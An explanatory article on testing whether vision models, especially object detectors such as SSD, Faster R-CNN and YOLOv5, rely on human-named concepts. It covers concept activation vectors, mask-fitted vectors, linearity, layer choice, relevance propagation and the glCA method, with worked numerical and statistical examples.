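# Testing Whether a Vision Model's Detections Rely on Named Concepts

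## What a concept test on a vision model asks

A concept test is a way to find out whether a vision model's output depends on something a person can name, such as "wheel", "striped" or "surfboard". These models are neural networks that turn an image's pixels into a result through a long series of numerical steps, and none of the intermediate numbers is labelled. An engineer can read all of them and still not know whether the model uses the wheels to recognise a car. To find out, the tester gathers images that show the concept and images that do not, works out how the network's internal numbers differ between the two groups, and then checks whether that difference affects the result.

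Much of the interest comes from driving and medicine. In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) write that networks are hard to explain and verify, and that this is the key limitation on deploying them in such fields. They also expect new regulation to demand more transparency. Three of the paper's four authors work at the car supplier Continental. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) give the example of a radiologist who wants to know whether a model used a lung nodule's size and spiky outline when it rated the nodule as malignant. If one concept gets a higher importance score than the other, the radiologist also needs to know whether the difference means anything. It may not, since Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) warn in *α-TCAV* that a widely used concept score can change enough between runs of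 the same analysis to reverse a conclusion without anyone noticing.

### Inside an object detector

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each detection has a box around an object, a class such as "person", and a confidence score.

The network computes in layers, each of which works on the numbers from the layer before. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations. In a convolutional network, the most common kind in this literature, a layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter produces one grid of activations, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), for example, describes the output of a detector's main network as C feature maps of a certain width and height. A layer with 512 channels on a grid of 38 by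 38 cells produces 739,328 activations per image. Each cell has 512 numbers, one per channel, and a concept vector is a direction in that 512-dimensional space.

SSD, a detector that concept researchers have tested, shows how activations become boxes. In *SSD*, Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015) replaced the final layers of an image-classification network with further layers that have ever coarser grids. Each cell in six of these grids has four or six candidate boxes of fixed shapes. For each box, small filters compute one score per class and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit the object. An image of 300 by 300 pixels gives 8,732 candidate boxes, so a version with twenty object classes computes about 175,000 class scores per image. Faster R-CNN, the other detector that Motzkus and colleagues tested, first uses a small network to propose regions that may contain an object,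 then classifies each proposal with a second part.

Neither design forces the network to produce one box per object, which is why several boxes often land on the same object, as *Soft-NMS* (2017) explains. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, discards every box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains until none is left. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector has three "person" boxes with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and the first two overlap by 0.7 while the third is elsewhere in the image. Suppression removes the 0.85 box and leaves two detections. SSD first drops all scores below 0.01, then suppresses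 at an overlap of 0.45 and keeps at most 200 detections. Some newer designs skip suppression. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolutional detector trained to give one box per object directly, as the DETR family of detectors already did, but adds that most convolutional detectors still rely on suppression.

A detector produces many scores, so the tester has to specify which of them a concept test is about. Motzkus and colleagues let the tester choose among the whole image, a selection of objects and a single detection.

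### Two datasets

Concept tests need images in which people have already marked the concepts, and many take them from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built it by merging five existing collections. It covers objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most labels are masks, which mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept, but textures and scenes are labelled only for the whole image. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) counts 63,305 images and 1,197 concept classes. Coverage is uneven, with an average of 854 images per part but only 38 per scene. The labels are also worth checking before use. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports that, after a manual check of a version of Broden repackaged as image crops, the researchers removed 27 concepts with unreliable labels and kept 143. The repackaging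 may have caused some of these problems, so the figure can't be applied to the original dataset.

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a standard dataset for training detectors. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and had workers outline 2.5 million objects from 91 categories; COCO's website lists 80 object categories and 1.5 million labelled objects. The researchers wanted objects in their usual surroundings. A search for "dog" mostly returned large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which tended to return pictures with many other objects too. An image in COCO has 7.7 labelled objects on average, against 3.0 in ImageNet, the best-known dataset for classification. Few objects in COCO appear alone, so a detector trained on it has many opportunities to use the surrounding objects as cues.

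### Global and local explanation

A global explanation describes a model's behavior over a whole population of images, such as whether the presence of wheels tends to raise the score for "car" across thousands of street scenes. A local explanation concerns one image or one detection, such as whether the wheels raised the score of a particular car in a particular photograph. Neither answer determines the other, since wheels may matter for most cars but make no difference to one whose wheels are hidden behind a hedge. Similarly, surfboards may be irrelevant to nearly all detected persons, because few have a surfboard nearby, and still matter a lot for the few at the beach.

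The most common local explanation is an attribution map, which marks how much each pixel contributed to a chosen output. The map shows where the important pixels are but not which feature mattered, so a bright patch over a wheel could reflect its roundness, its spokes or the dark colour of the tyre. A concept vector represents a named concept, but it is global because it is learned from many images, so on its own it doesn't show whether the model used that concept in any one of them. Motzkus and colleagues combine the two, using a vector learned from many images to examine a single detection.

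### Four questions under one name

Researchers use "concept test" for at least four different questions:

1. Does a given layer encode the concept?
2. Does the concept vector capture that concept, or a companion that tends to appear with it?
3. Does this output depend on the concept?
4. Is that dependence a fault?

The usual evidence that a layer encodes a concept comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations to tell images that contain the concept from images that don't. If the probe does well on new images, the layer holds information about the concept, but the model may not use it. Schnoor and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, makes it for probes in general. Experiments on language rather than vision support the distinction. In *Probing the Probing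 Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property from a text-processing network well above chance even when that property varied at random in the data. Networks evidently retain information that their task does not require. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses.

A probe can also be accurate without capturing the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, use the term concept alignment for the degree to which a vector captures the intended concept, and they showed that accuracy does not measure it. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", collected images without a horse that this probe mistook for horse images, and trained a second probe with only those mistakes as its "horse" examples. Over 148 concepts, the second probes still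 reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. They could therefore predict the concept most of the time from other features, perhaps fields or fences.

An output depends on a concept if changing the concept would change the score, and even high probe accuracy can't establish this. The question also needs to specify whether other concepts are already known. Teneggi and Sulam give the example of a model whose score for "dog" goes up with "stick", even though "stick" adds nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.

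Whether relying on context is a fault depends on what the detector is for, and the sources disagree. Lin and colleagues wrote that detecting sunglasses, mobile phones or chairs depends heavily on context, and they chose their photographs so that detectors could learn from it. Motzkus and colleagues found attribution on surfboards when a COCO-trained detector detected persons, and they treated this as reliance on something unnecessary. Both positions are reasonable, because context helps a detector find a small, blurred chair at a table but hurts when an object appears without the objects that usually accompany it.

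The four answers can differ for a single detection, such as a "person" detected beside a surfboard with a score of 0.9. The detector also has to find surfboards, so some layer almost certainly encodes them. If the vector is well aligned with the concept and the person's score stays at 0.9 when the surfboard is removed from the image, the detector encodes the surfboard but does not use it for this detection. Now suppose that all the surfboard images used to build the vector show the sea, and the vector has captured waves. The person's score may well respond to a change along that vector, and the tester will report a dependence on surfboards that is really a dependence on water. In a third case, the vector is sound and the score falls to 0.6 without the surfboard. The dependence is real, but it hardly matters to someone searching a holiday archive. It could matter in a car, because a detector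 that relies on accompanying objects may give a lower score to a person who has none.

### Two senses of "test"

The word "test" has two meanings in this literature. Motzkus and colleagues use it to mean inspecting for faults, as an engineer tests a component. Their method produces a map, and the tester checks whether the highlighted pixels lie on the surfboard. This inspection can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't measure how often a similar patch would be highlighted for a concept that makes no difference. Teneggi and Sulam use "test" in the statistical sense, meaning a fixed procedure that controls how often it mistakes such a concept for one that matters.

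In a hypothetical experiment, an engineer has 20 photographs in which a vision model has detected a person beside a surfboard. She makes two copies of each, painting out the surfboard in one and a patch of background the same size in the other. She then records which edit lowers the model's detection score for the person more.

The *null hypothesis* is the statement that the test is designed to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that painting out the surfboard has no more effect than painting out background, so either edit is equally likely to have the larger effect. If this is true, the surfboard edit should have the larger effect in about 10 of the 20 photographs.

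She counts 15 out of 20. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.021, the probability of getting 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The *significance level*, written α, is the threshold she fixes before looking at the data. She rejects the null hypothesis if p ≤ α. With α at 0.05, she rejects it at a count of 15 but not at 14, for which p is 0.058.

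A *false positive* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. The significance level limits how often this happens. In this experiment the limit is 5%, but the actual rate is 2.1% because counts can only be whole numbers. If she ran the same experiment on 1,000 concepts that make no difference, about 21 would appear to matter, so tests of many concepts need a further correction.

*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, for an effect of a given size. Suppose the surfboard edit has the larger effect in 75% of all such photographs. With 20 photographs, the chance of reaching the required 15 is 62%, so she would miss a substantial effect more than a third of the time. With 40 photographs, where the threshold is 26, the power rises to 95%. A failure to reject is therefore only weak evidence against an effect when there are few images.

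Her experiment tests for dependence across a population of photographs. For a single detection, she would have only one photograph and one result, so a statistical test would need another source of repetitions. She also painted out the surfboard itself. If she had used a concept vector instead, the p-value would apply to whatever the vector had captured, which could include the sea.

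## How a named concept is turned into a direction inside the network

The way a tester computes a concept vector partly determines what it captures. In every method, the tester first chooses a layer, runs the concept set through the network and records each image's activations a, with a label t that is +1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it does not. In the formulas below, μ₁ is the mean of the activations over the concept images and μ₀ is the mean over the other images. Each method produces a vector v, which testers usually rescale to length 1 because they use only its direction.

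### The weights of a classifier

Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in 2018, and *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) still treats their version as the established one. The tester trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation in a by a weight in v, adds the products and a constant b, and predicts that the image shows the concept if the total, v·a + b, is above zero. The points where the total is exactly zero form a hyperplane, the counterpart of a flat plane in a space with more dimensions. The weights v are the hyperplane's normal, a vector at right angles to it that points towards the side with the concept images.

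The usual classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). In its simplest form it solves

minimise |v|² subject to t(v·a + b) ≥ 1 for every image.

The solution is the hyperplane with the widest gap to the nearest images on either side. Logistic regression, which fits a probability, is the common alternative. Both methods train v only to sort the images correctly, and a weight can help with sorting even if it is unrelated to the concept.

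### The difference of means

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turned the problem round. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas their method, Pattern-CAV, predicts each activation from the label. The slope of that regression is

v = cov(a, t) / var(t),

the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the variance of the label. Since the label has only two values, v points along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the two means.

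FastCAV uses v ∝ μ₁ − μ, where μ is the mean over all the images. Because μ lies on the line between μ₁ and μ₀, FastCAV and Pattern-CAV give the same direction whatever the sizes of the two groups. Schnoor and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2019, before either name was in use.

The classifier and the difference of means can give different directions, as an example with two activations shows. Suppose the concept raises the first activation by 1 on average and does not change the second, so that μ₁ − μ₀ = (1, 0). Both activations also vary from image to image with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both respond to brightness. The covariance matrix of this noise, Σ, has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it.

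Pattern-CAV gives (1, 0). The best linear classifier for normally distributed activations with this noise is Fisher's linear discriminant, which points along Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Here Σ⁻¹ has the rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), both divided by 0.36, so the discriminant points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the Pattern-CAV direction.

The negative weight cancels noise that the two activations share. A bright image raises both, and subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first removes much of the effect. Along (1, 0), the means of the two groups of images are 1 apart with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and a threshold halfway between the means sorts 69% of images correctly. Along (1, −0.8), the means are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 0.6 and accuracy rises to 80%.

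The discriminant is therefore the better direction for recognising the concept, but it can mislead a tester about how the concept affects the output. Suppose the rest of the network computes a class score by adding the first activation to twice the second. Adding the concept, a step of (1, 0), raises the score by 1. A step along the discriminant, (1, −0.8), changes it by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the score.

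Angles of this size occur in real networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared SVM vectors with mean differences in seven networks and found average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90, or angles of about 36 and 26 degrees. The two vectors are this close partly because an SVM's v is a weighted sum of the images nearest to the hyperplane, with positive weights for concept images and negative weights for the others. With 50 images in each group and hundreds of thousands of activations, most images count as near. If all the images had equal weight, the sum would be the difference of means.

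Fisher's discriminant is rarely practical. It equals the difference of means if the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every direction, but otherwise it requires an estimate of the noise covariance Σ. The layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues examined in Inception-v3, an image classifier, have about 206,000 activations per image on average, so some 21 billion distinct variances and covariances must be estimated from 120 images. The discriminant reached an accuracy of 76% on that network, against 95% for the difference of means, although it was the more accurate of the two on another network, ViT-B/16.

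Pahde and colleagues tested which vector is closer to the true direction by using images in which they controlled the concept. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the images of one class in a set of hand X-rays. They also generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts. Because they could produce each image with and without the concept, they took the resulting change in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the networks they tested, the difference of means was closer to this direction, while the SVM was better at separating the images. The comparison favours a method that averages differences, because the true direction is itself defined as a difference, but a tester needs that difference to simulate adding the concept.

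SVM vectors also depend on the scale of each activation. If one activation's values are a thousand times larger than the others, the SVM gives it a correspondingly smaller weight, so v has only a small component along that activation even when it encodes the concept. Rescaling the activations before training reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues write that testers often skip this step.

The difference of means loses its advantage when another feature regularly appears with the concept, as the sea does with surfboards, because that feature also shifts the mean. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that if 99 of 100 concept images contain such a feature, the one image without it barely changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust to that image. When they varied the number of images per group from 10 to 250, classifiers kept improving with more images but the difference of means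 did not. They therefore recommend the difference of means when images are scarce and a classifier when there are plenty.

### Weights fitted to masks

A label for a whole image indicates that there is a wheel somewhere in the picture, but not where. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used Broden's pixel masks to supply the location. For each channel k they chose a threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counted over all images and positions. They then predicted a mask for image x from a weighted sum of the channels that exceed their thresholds:

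M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ]).

Aₖ(x) is the channel's grid of activations, 1[…] equals 1 at positions where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w to minimise a cross-entropy loss, averaged over pixels and images:

−[α L log M + (1 − α)(1 − L) log(1 − M)].

L is the human-drawn mask, with 1 for concept pixels and 0 for the rest. The factor α is 1 minus the concept's average share of the image. For a concept that fills 5% of the image on average, α is 0.95 and each concept pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. Without this factor, predicting an empty mask would be nearly optimal for small objects.

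The weights w form a concept vector with one number per channel. Strictly, they apply to the zeros and ones, not to the activations. Motzkus and colleagues, who used Net2Vec vectors, CAVs and Pattern-CAVs on object detectors, describe a version of Net2Vec that keeps the actual values of the strongest activations.

Fong and Vedaldi mainly wanted to find out whether single channels represent concepts, as earlier work had suggested. On average, combinations of channels did better than the best single channel, by up to a factor of four for some colours. The last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet has 256 channels, of which about 50 were enough to recognise most kinds of concept in an image and about 15 were enough for scenes. For predicting masks, performance peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. This is good evidence for using a vector rather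 than a single channel, at least in the older networks they studied.

Mask-trained vectors are useful when the tester wants to locate a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted vectors to masks using the activations directly, and found that the vector for "car" responded to shiny metal, while the classifier's vector responded to wheels and road. The mask-trained vectors were less accurate at recognising concepts in ordinary photographs, at 63% against 83% for the classifier's vectors. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds, the mask-trained vectors were slightly more accurate, at 59% against 55%. Someone has to draw the masks, however, and a concept such as "high contrast" has no outline to draw.

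### Regions and clusters instead of one direction

All the vectors so far represent a concept by a single direction, which can fail when the concept's images form separate groups. Suppose they form two equal groups, at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the other images lie around (0, 0). The concept images and the other images then have the same mean, so the difference between the means is zero, and no straight line separates the two sets.

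Concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2022, allow for such cases. As Motzkus and colleagues describe the method, it separates concept images from others with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two sets of activations are. The boundary can then curve, and the concept can occupy several separate patches. The tester examines an image by measuring how densely the concept's images surround it. However, the method no longer provides a single direction along which to move the activations. Motzkus and colleagues used only linear vectors.

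Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *GCPV*, fitted a separate vector to each labelled object and generalised afterwards. Their Guided Concept Projection Vector for an object is the set of channel weights v that minimises

mean |σ(P) − c| + (1/C)(‖v‖₁ + ‖v‖₂),

where P is the weighted sum of the channels enlarged to the size of the image, c is the object's mask and C is the number of channels. The second term keeps the weights small. The researchers then grouped the vectors by distance and used the average of each group as a global vector.

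In a layer of the object detector YOLOv5, the vectors for "car" fell into three groups: near cars, distant cars and cars in between. The average of all vectors for a concept predicted masks at least as well as Net2Vec in six of seven categories, judged by the best overlap with the true mask. The vectors for "car", "bus" and "truck" were partly mixed together, which the researchers linked to COCO's "truck" label, since it also covers pickups and vans. The method requires a separate optimisation for every object. The researchers left out objects that filled less than 2.5% of the image, so the results do not cover the smallest objects, which are among the hardest to detect.

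Most of these methods predate 2025 and are now mainly historical, although SVM vectors remain the usual baseline. Recent work tends to favour the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend it as a direct replacement for the SVM because it is 46 times faster on average and varies less when the tester draws new random images. Schnoor and colleagues list both formulas for the difference of means as typical choices. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues choose the method according to the number of images and whether masks are available. None of these papers supports using the difference of means for every purpose. The two-dimensional example suggests that this is because a direction can be good for recognising a concept but poor for changing it.

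### Is the concept linear?

Representing a concept as a single direction assumes that the layer encodes the concept linearly. The weaker form of this assumption is that a hyperplane separates the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The stronger form is that adding the concept to any image shifts the activations in the same direction. A classifier needs only the weaker form, but a tester who moves activations along v to simulate adding the concept relies on the stronger one.

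Perfect separation of the training images is not evidence even for the weaker claim. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 images with each concept and 50 without, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable. The classifiers used activations from a late layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. That layer produces about 100,000 activations per image. A classifier separates the 100 images if its weights make v·a + b equal the label of each image. These 100 equations with about 100,000 unknowns have a solution even when the labels are random, unless the activations of some images are exact combinations of others.

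Accuracy on new images is therefore the figure to look at. If one hyperplane separates the training images perfectly, infinitely many others do too, so the direction the tester gets depends on the training algorithm. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the hyperplane with the widest gap between the two sets of images, as an SVM does, while Adam, another popular algorithm, produces noticeably different weights.

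Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested the stronger claim. They took pairs of images that differed only in the concept and recorded the difference in activations for each pair. One set of pairs showed clothes with altered surface textures, and the other showed slides of lymph-node tissue with the contrast changed by 3%. They stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix. If the concept always shifted the activations in the same direction, every row would be a multiple of one vector and the matrix would have rank one. A singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the single vector that comes closest to this ideal, and the researchers reported how accurately it reproduced the matrix:

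| Layer of Inception-v3, from early to late | Textures | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 24% | 50% |
| Mixed 5c | 40% | 37% |
| Mixed 6d | 40% | 80% |
| Mixed 7b | 44% | 84% |

Contrast is fairly close to a single direction in the two later layers, but textures are not close to one in any of the four layers. Even the best possible concept vector would therefore misrepresent how adding a texture changes most individual images. Pfau and colleagues treat these figures as a limit on every method based on concept vectors.

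The paper is inconsistent about what its figures measure. The printed formula measures the part of the matrix that the single vector misses, but the table's caption and the discussion treat the figures as the part that it reproduces. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better. When the researchers used concept vectors to predict which of two images was more sensitive to a concept, they were right for 92% of pairs with contrast but only 64% with textures. Two datasets and one type of network are too few for a general estimate, but they show that linearity varies with the concept and the layer, so a tester can't assume it.

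### Does one layer suffice?

The choice of layer seems to matter, since the figure for contrast was 37% in one layer and 84% in another. Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked textures by how early and how well each block of ResNet50 learned them during training. "Wave" ranked first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

Choosing the layer with the highest classifier accuracy is common but doesn't solve the problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations along a vector for "dog" and checked whether the scores for dog breeds rose more than other scores. They did in most layers, but not clearly in several late layers, even though classifier accuracy generally increases with depth.

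When Mikriukov and colleagues joined the vectors from three layers of YOLOv5 end to end, the average purity of their clusters rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. Purity is the share of vectors that belong to their cluster's most common concept. A joined vector is suitable for comparing objects but awkward for simulating a change, because a change in an early layer also alters the later ones. Testing several layers separately is simpler but requires more tests.

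### Does averaging over positions lose anything?

In a convolutional layer, the tester can either give every position in the grid its own weight or average over positions and keep one weight per channel. Motzkus and colleagues averaged, which leaves far fewer numbers in the vector and takes less computation. For the difference of means, averaging the activations first gives the same result as averaging the finished vector, but a classifier retrained on averaged activations generally ends up with different weights.

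In experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, averaging raised accuracy on new images from 83% to 85% for classifiers and from 63% to 73% for mask-trained vectors. One reason is that a vector with separate weights for each position can depend on where things happen to appear in the training images. The classifier for "building", for example, often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky, and averaging made this much less common.

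These results come from objects that fill at least 1% of the image, and results for smaller objects could be worse. If a wheel covers 4 of the 1,444 cells in a 38 by 38 grid and produces an activation of 10 in each, it raises the channel's average by only 0.028. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest taking the maximum over positions instead, which would preserve the signal, but they did not test it. It remains unclear how well either approach would work for a detector that has to find distant pedestrians.

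### Does the concept set cover the concept?

A concept vector can only represent what its example images show. YOLOv5 has three groups of "car" vectors, so a concept set with only close-up cars would probably produce a vector for near cars. Using that vector to test the detection of a distant car could then miss a real dependence on the concept. Adding more close-up images would not fix this. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images per concept because accuracy levelled off at around that number, but they measured accuracy on other images from the same collections.

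Pfau and colleagues note that even a simple concept like "red" can be defined by plain patches of colour or by red objects. They advise drawing images equally from every class, because a set of red images that were mostly fire engines would also define "fire engine".

The images without the concept matter as much as those with it, because the vector describes the contrast between the two groups. Researchers usually compare the concept with random photographs. Most random photographs lack a strong pattern, so the vector for "striped" may partly encode the presence of any strong pattern. Pfau and colleagues instead compared each concept with others of its kind, such as stripes with dots and zigzags. All of these are patterns, so the comparison leaves mainly what is particular to stripes.

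## Testing a single detection for a concept

Global-to-local Concept Attribution (glCA), a method from Motzkus and colleagues, takes a finished concept vector and one detection, such as a car with a score of 0.9. It produces an attribution map for that detection, filtered through the vector. If the vector represents "wheel", the map should highlight the pixels through which wheels contributed to the car's score.

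The tester divides the network at the layer the concept vector comes from. The early part, g, turns pixels into that layer's activations, and the late part, h, turns those activations into detections. The tester passes the car's score back through h, filters the values that reach the layer, and passes the filtered values back through g to the pixels.

### Passing a score back to the pixels

The backward pass uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP divides a score among the neurons of each layer in turn, from the output to the input, and a neuron's share is its relevance. The activation of neuron j depends on a sum zⱼ of contributions zᵢⱼ from the neurons i in the layer before. LRP divides the relevance of j in proportion to these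 contributions:

Rᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the shares it receives, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 0.8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons. Those neurons get shares of 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. If this holds in every layer, the pixel relevances add up to the starting score, so a tester can read each pixel's relevance as its share of that score. This property, called relevance conservation, is not specific to images. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to text classification.

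The rule can produce extreme relevances when negative contributions nearly cancel positive ones. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, zⱼ is only 0.1, and the two neurons get relevances of 24 and −23.2. These still add up to 0.8, but they would be far larger than everything else in the map. Researchers therefore use variants such as LRP-ε, which adds a small number to zⱼ so that the division can't produce such extremes, and LRP-α1β0, which divides the relevance among the positive contributions only. Motzkus and colleagues found no best practice for object detectors, so they followed a common practice for classifiers and used LRP-ε in the late layers and LRP-α1β0 in the earlier ones. They preferred LRP to other methods because its maps are sparse and it needs only one backward pass, but they note that the tester could use any method that works backwards through the network.

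### Choosing where the backward pass starts

A detector has thousands of outputs, and the tester's choice among them determines what the map explains. Motzkus and colleagues start only from class scores, not box coordinates, so the map explains why the detector classified the object as a car but not why it put the box where it did.

To test a single detection, the tester sets every output to zero except the score of the detected class in its box. To test a selection of objects, the tester keeps the scores of several boxes or classes. Relevance can't flow back through non-maximum suppression, which only sorts and discards boxes, so the software has to trace each surviving detection to the candidate box it came from.

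The third option covers the whole image and does not use suppression. The tester keeps all the positive outputs, sets the negative ones to zero, and scales the result to between 0 and 1. This clipping prevents outputs from cancelling each other. Suppose a wheel's pixels receive a relevance of 0.6 through a positive output for "car" and −0.5 through a negative output for "person". Without clipping, the map would show 0.1, which would understate the wheel's relevance. Clipping keeps the value at 0.6 but removes the information that the wheel counted against "person".

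The whole-image option also gives more weight to objects with many candidate boxes. For example, relevance might flow back from twelve boxes that overlap a nearby car but only two that overlap a distant one. To test the distant car, a tester should therefore start from its detection alone.

### Filtering relevance through the concept vector

At the chosen layer, each position in the grid has one relevance value per channel. Motzkus and colleagues print the filtering step as

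R_CAV = R · v,

where R is the relevance and v is the concept vector. The formula has two plausible readings, which give different results. Take a layer with three channels, a relevance of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at some position and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6, 0).

If the dot stands for multiplication channel by channel, the result is (0.5 × 0.8, 0.3 × 0.6, 0.2 × 0) = (0.4, 0.18, 0). Each channel's relevance is scaled by its weight in the vector.

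If the formula describes an orthogonal projection, the tester computes the inner product, 0.4 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.58, and then multiplies the concept vector by it to get (0.464, 0.348, 0). The channels then always have the same proportions as the concept vector, and the relevance determines only the overall size at that position.

The paper does not make clear which reading is intended. It describes relevance as "linearly projected in the direction of the concept", which suggests the second reading, but the printed formula has no second multiplication by v. Taken literally as an inner product, the formula would give a single number, with no rule for dividing it among the channels. The paper also describes an older method as the special case in which the vector selects one channel, but that fits both readings, because both give (0.5, 0, 0) when v = (1, 0, 0).

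With a relevance of (0.5, 0, 0.5), channel-wise weighting gives (0.4, 0, 0), while projection gives (0.32, 0.24, 0) and so assigns relevance to a channel that had none. If the tester reverses the vector so that it points away from wheels, every value in the map changes sign under channel-wise weighting, but the map stays the same under projection because the inner product also changes sign and cancels the reversal. Anyone who reproduces the method should state which version they used.

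### What the loss of conservation costs

Neither version conserves relevance. In the example, total relevance falls from 1 to 0.58 under channel-wise weighting and to 0.812 under projection. Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it reasonable, because the step is meant to remove information unrelated to the concept.

The total relevance left after channel-wise weighting depends on how the concept vector's weights are spread across channels, as well as on the detection. Suppose a concept is spread evenly over all 512 channels of a layer. In a vector of length 1, each weight is about 0.044, so the weighting leaves only 4.4% of the relevance, whatever the detection relied on. A concept that occupies a single channel would keep all of that channel's relevance. A fainter map for "sky" than for "wheel" may therefore mean only that "sky" is spread over more channels.

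Projection has the opposite problem, because it can create relevance. If all the relevance is in the first channel, (1, 0, 0), projecting it onto (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives (0.64, 0.48, 0). These values add up to 112% of the original relevance, so their sum can't be the concept's share of the score.

The tester can still rank the pixels in a glCA map, and comparisons between images that use the same vector are safer than comparisons between concepts. But the tester can't conclude that wheels contributed, say, 30% of the car's score.

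### The wheel ranking

Motzkus and colleagues tested an SSD detector built on VGG and a Faster R-CNN built on a ResNet, both already trained on COCO. They took their concepts from the part labels in Broden, a dataset on which neither detector was trained. They kept only concepts that had many labelled images and that a classifier could recognise with over 85% accuracy. They then chose among these at random, while making sure to include both object parts, such as eyes, and things like clouds and water. The results therefore apply to concepts that the detectors encode well.

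For "wheel", the maps concentrated on the wheels with every starting option, whereas ordinary LRP highlighted the whole vehicle. The maps depended on the method used to compute the concept vector. CAVs and Net2Vec vectors gave the most focused maps in a suitable layer but changed considerably from layer to layer. Pattern-CAVs were more stable, but their maps were more scattered and covered pixels outside the concept. In numerical checks, glCA's pixel rankings did better than random ones.

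The researchers then compared the relevance at the layer before and after filtering, and sorted the images by how much of the relevance lay along the vector. Images with similar values showed the concept at a similar size and in similar surroundings. For "wheel", the wheel's orientation and the type of vehicle were also similar. Motzkus and colleagues conclude that a concept vector represents certain typical views and not the whole concept. In their example, the vector may fit a medium-sized wheel on a bicycle seen from the side but not the small wheels of an aeroplane or an office chair.

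This agrees with the separate groups of near and distant cars that Mikriukov and colleagues found in YOLOv5. It isn't proof, however, because the researchers judged the resemblance by eye, and an image can rank low either because the vector doesn't match its wheels or because the detector made little use of them. Office chairs have small wheels, and a detector can presumably recognise a chair from its seat and back. To separate the two explanations, a tester could check whether the vector distinguishes images of chair wheels from similar images without wheels. If it does, the chairs rank low because the detector makes little use of their wheels.

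An empty map is hard to interpret. The detector may not have used the wheel, but it may also be that the wheel was an unusual kind, the tester chose the wrong layer, or the layer doesn't encode wheels linearly.

### Debugging without an error rate

glCA is incomplete as a statistical test because it has no null hypothesis, no threshold above which a map counts as evidence, and no known false positive rate. Almost any vector produces some map. In the three-channel example, channel-wise weighting with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), chosen with no concept in mind, gives (0.3, 0, 0.16). The total is 0.46, compared with 0.58 for the concept vector, and the method provides no way to judge whether that difference is large. If the software scales each map to its own maximum before colouring it, the two maps may look equally convincing.

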